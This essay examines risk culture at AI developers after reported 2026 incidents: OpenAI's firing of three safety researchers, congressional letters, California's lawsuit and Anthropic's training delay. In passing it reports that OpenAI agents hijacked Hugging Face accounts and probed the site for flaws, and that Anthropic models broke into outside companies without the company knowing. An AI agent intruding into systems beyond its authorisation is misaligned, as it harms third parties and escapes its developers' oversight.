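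The statement replied to the researchers' letter but gave no details of what they had done. OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had broken the rules more than once and that the problem "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator, which implies that this work was at least part of it. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns and strongly agrees with the three researchers' recommendations.

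Later reports add a possible reason for the company's suspicion. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, which had worked with METR on the investigation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs, and that the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A company in that position might well become stricter about secrets. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use deleted messages to show whether there was a leak.

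Both explanations could also be true. Someone may break a rule, and a company may enforce it only because that person has become inconvenient. To tell the difference, an investigator would compare these cases with how the company treated staff outside the safety teams who had mishandled similar information, and would check whether the rules had been written down beforehand. The researchers say that the company was still working out its policies for the METR investigation while the investigation was under way. If so, at least some of those policies were less clear than the phrase "clear policies" suggests.

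The Safety and Security Committee could have someone independent read the files and announce only whether the company had applied its rules evenly. This would not require publishing any secrets.

In the meantime, staff have to decide whether to speak up based on what they think happened. In the earlier illustration, an employee who saw a 30% chance of action would speak up as long as the chance of retaliation seemed below 15%. If the firings raise the perceived chance of retaliation from 10% to 20%, the employee stays silent, even if OpenAI's version is entirely accurate. The researchers ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would reduce the fear with little effort and without admitting fault.

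Their letter also contains some evidence in OpenAI's favour. It describes a company where people could raise concerns and disagree openly until that week, and former employees with a grievance have little reason to invent this. But the two employees' warning reportedly lost out to the release schedule. Together, these accounts suggest that OpenAI may have had fairly good psychological safety but a poor safety climate, so that people could object without fear but their objections had little effect.

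### Lawmakers and the courts ask for records

The House Democrats wrote on 29 October, five days before the midterm elections. They asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information and to keep the pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight exists. They also requested answers by 13 November to 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

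An earlier exchange gives some idea of how much such letters produce. On 10 August, Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led both efforts, asked OpenAI for information about the breach, and the company replied on 31 August. According to Casar, the reply relied on sources including a conference talk, the company's blog post and the assessments by METR and Redwood Research. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the agents' logs. The lawmakers later complained that it had also left out the two employees' warning.

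California has a stronger means of getting documents. It sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). No court has tested this allegation yet. Whether the company could have foreseen the attack depends largely on who knew what in May and June, so the case could bring out the emails and on-call records that would confirm or correct the published timeline.

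Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings expose the danger of letting companies police themselves. His argument doesn't depend on which side is right about the three researchers, because the company that dismissed them currently also decides how much anyone else learns about the reasons. The EU Code considers it a sign of a healthy culture that a company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities, but this hardly applies here because METR is an evaluator, not an authority.

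### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic had also disclosed by 10 August that its models had broken into outside companies in three incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026), which stresses that this happened without Anthropic's knowledge. The company found the evidence after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. There is no published record of staff warnings comparable to OpenAI's, which could mean that nobody at Anthropic noticed anything, or that nobody has described it publicly.

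The better evidence about Anthropic concerns its leaders. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller research continues. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

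Anthropic's delay has two advantages over OpenAI's pause as a signal to staff. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and no written rule required it, because Anthropic had earlier in the year dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Waiting also has a financial cost. If the next model brought in an extra $10 billion a year (an invented figure), a six-week delay would postpone more than $1.1 billion of revenue.

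The training delay may have very little direct benefit. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length.

This estimate is a good reason to doubt that the delay protects the world much, but it has little bearing on the company's culture. An engineer who has just seen the chief executive delay the company's most important project for security work has a stronger argument when a manager next wants to skip a test. Whether engineers make that argument and win it depends on the managers between them and the chief executive.

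The delay could have other explanations, since it may win favour with regulators and customers, and a company that needed six weeks for engineering reasons could present them as caution. Outsiders will be able to check a few things in January, such as whether Anthropic finished the security work before it started training or simply started when the six weeks were up. A competitor's release in the meantime would be a harder test, because waiting would then hurt Anthropic more than Amodei expected when he announced the delay.

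Former staff have revealed less about risk culture than the headlines suggest. NPR reports that the Hugging Face breach contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading. CBS News refers to an Anthropic whistleblower, apparently the same person, who has testified about the dangers of AI. A warning about the whole technology, prompted partly by a rival's accident, shows what one well-informed person fears. To be evidence about Anthropic's risk culture, it would have to describe a particular problem that someone reported there and how managers responded.

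Neither Google DeepMind nor its staff seems to have given a public account of how an internal warning was passed on within the company. The lack of an account is no reason to think that warnings are passed on better there than at other developers.

### How much weight insiders' accounts can bear

Journalists hear from employees who are willing to talk, and almost any large company has some. Suppose two developers each employ 4,000 people, and 2% of staff at one (80 people) and 30% at the other (1,200 people) believe that managers ignore safety warnings. A reporter who needs two sources could find them at either company, and the two articles might be very similar.

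Testimony about a specific event doesn't have to represent the views of the whole staff. If two employees out of 4,000 sent a warning and an executive replied that the tests had to move fast, that exchange took place even if everyone else was content. Its weight as evidence depends on whether the emails exist and what the rest of the correspondence contains. The reported warning at OpenAI is therefore better evidence than the general claim that its culture has changed, even though named people made that claim.

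Companies also choose what to disclose. The embarrassing parts of OpenAI's timeline are credible, because a company would gain nothing by inventing a June alert that its staff allowed to pass. The timeline is less reliable as a complete account. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May. OpenAI had described some activity there that month in its technical report, but said it had no evidence of a link with the July breach. Blumenthal wrote that new evidence pointed to a wider campaign than OpenAI had disclosed, and cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. By late September OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying affected organisations, so some of the later revelations came from the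 company's own search.

The closest thing to a count of staff opinion is an open letter calling for slower AI development, which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed in July. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. That is too many people to dismiss as a few malcontents, but the letter did not count employees who disagreed or were afraid to sign. It was also about the pace of the whole industry, so someone could sign it and still trust their own manager completely.

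The petition does not show whether safety staff already had low confidence in managers before the breach, or whether that confidence fell after the firings. If OpenAI had run an anonymous survey every quarter asking its safety teams whether they expected managers to act on a warning, the answers from March, June and October would show both. The company may hold such figures, but no AI developer has published a series of them, so outsiders can only compare a few people's accounts with the company's own.
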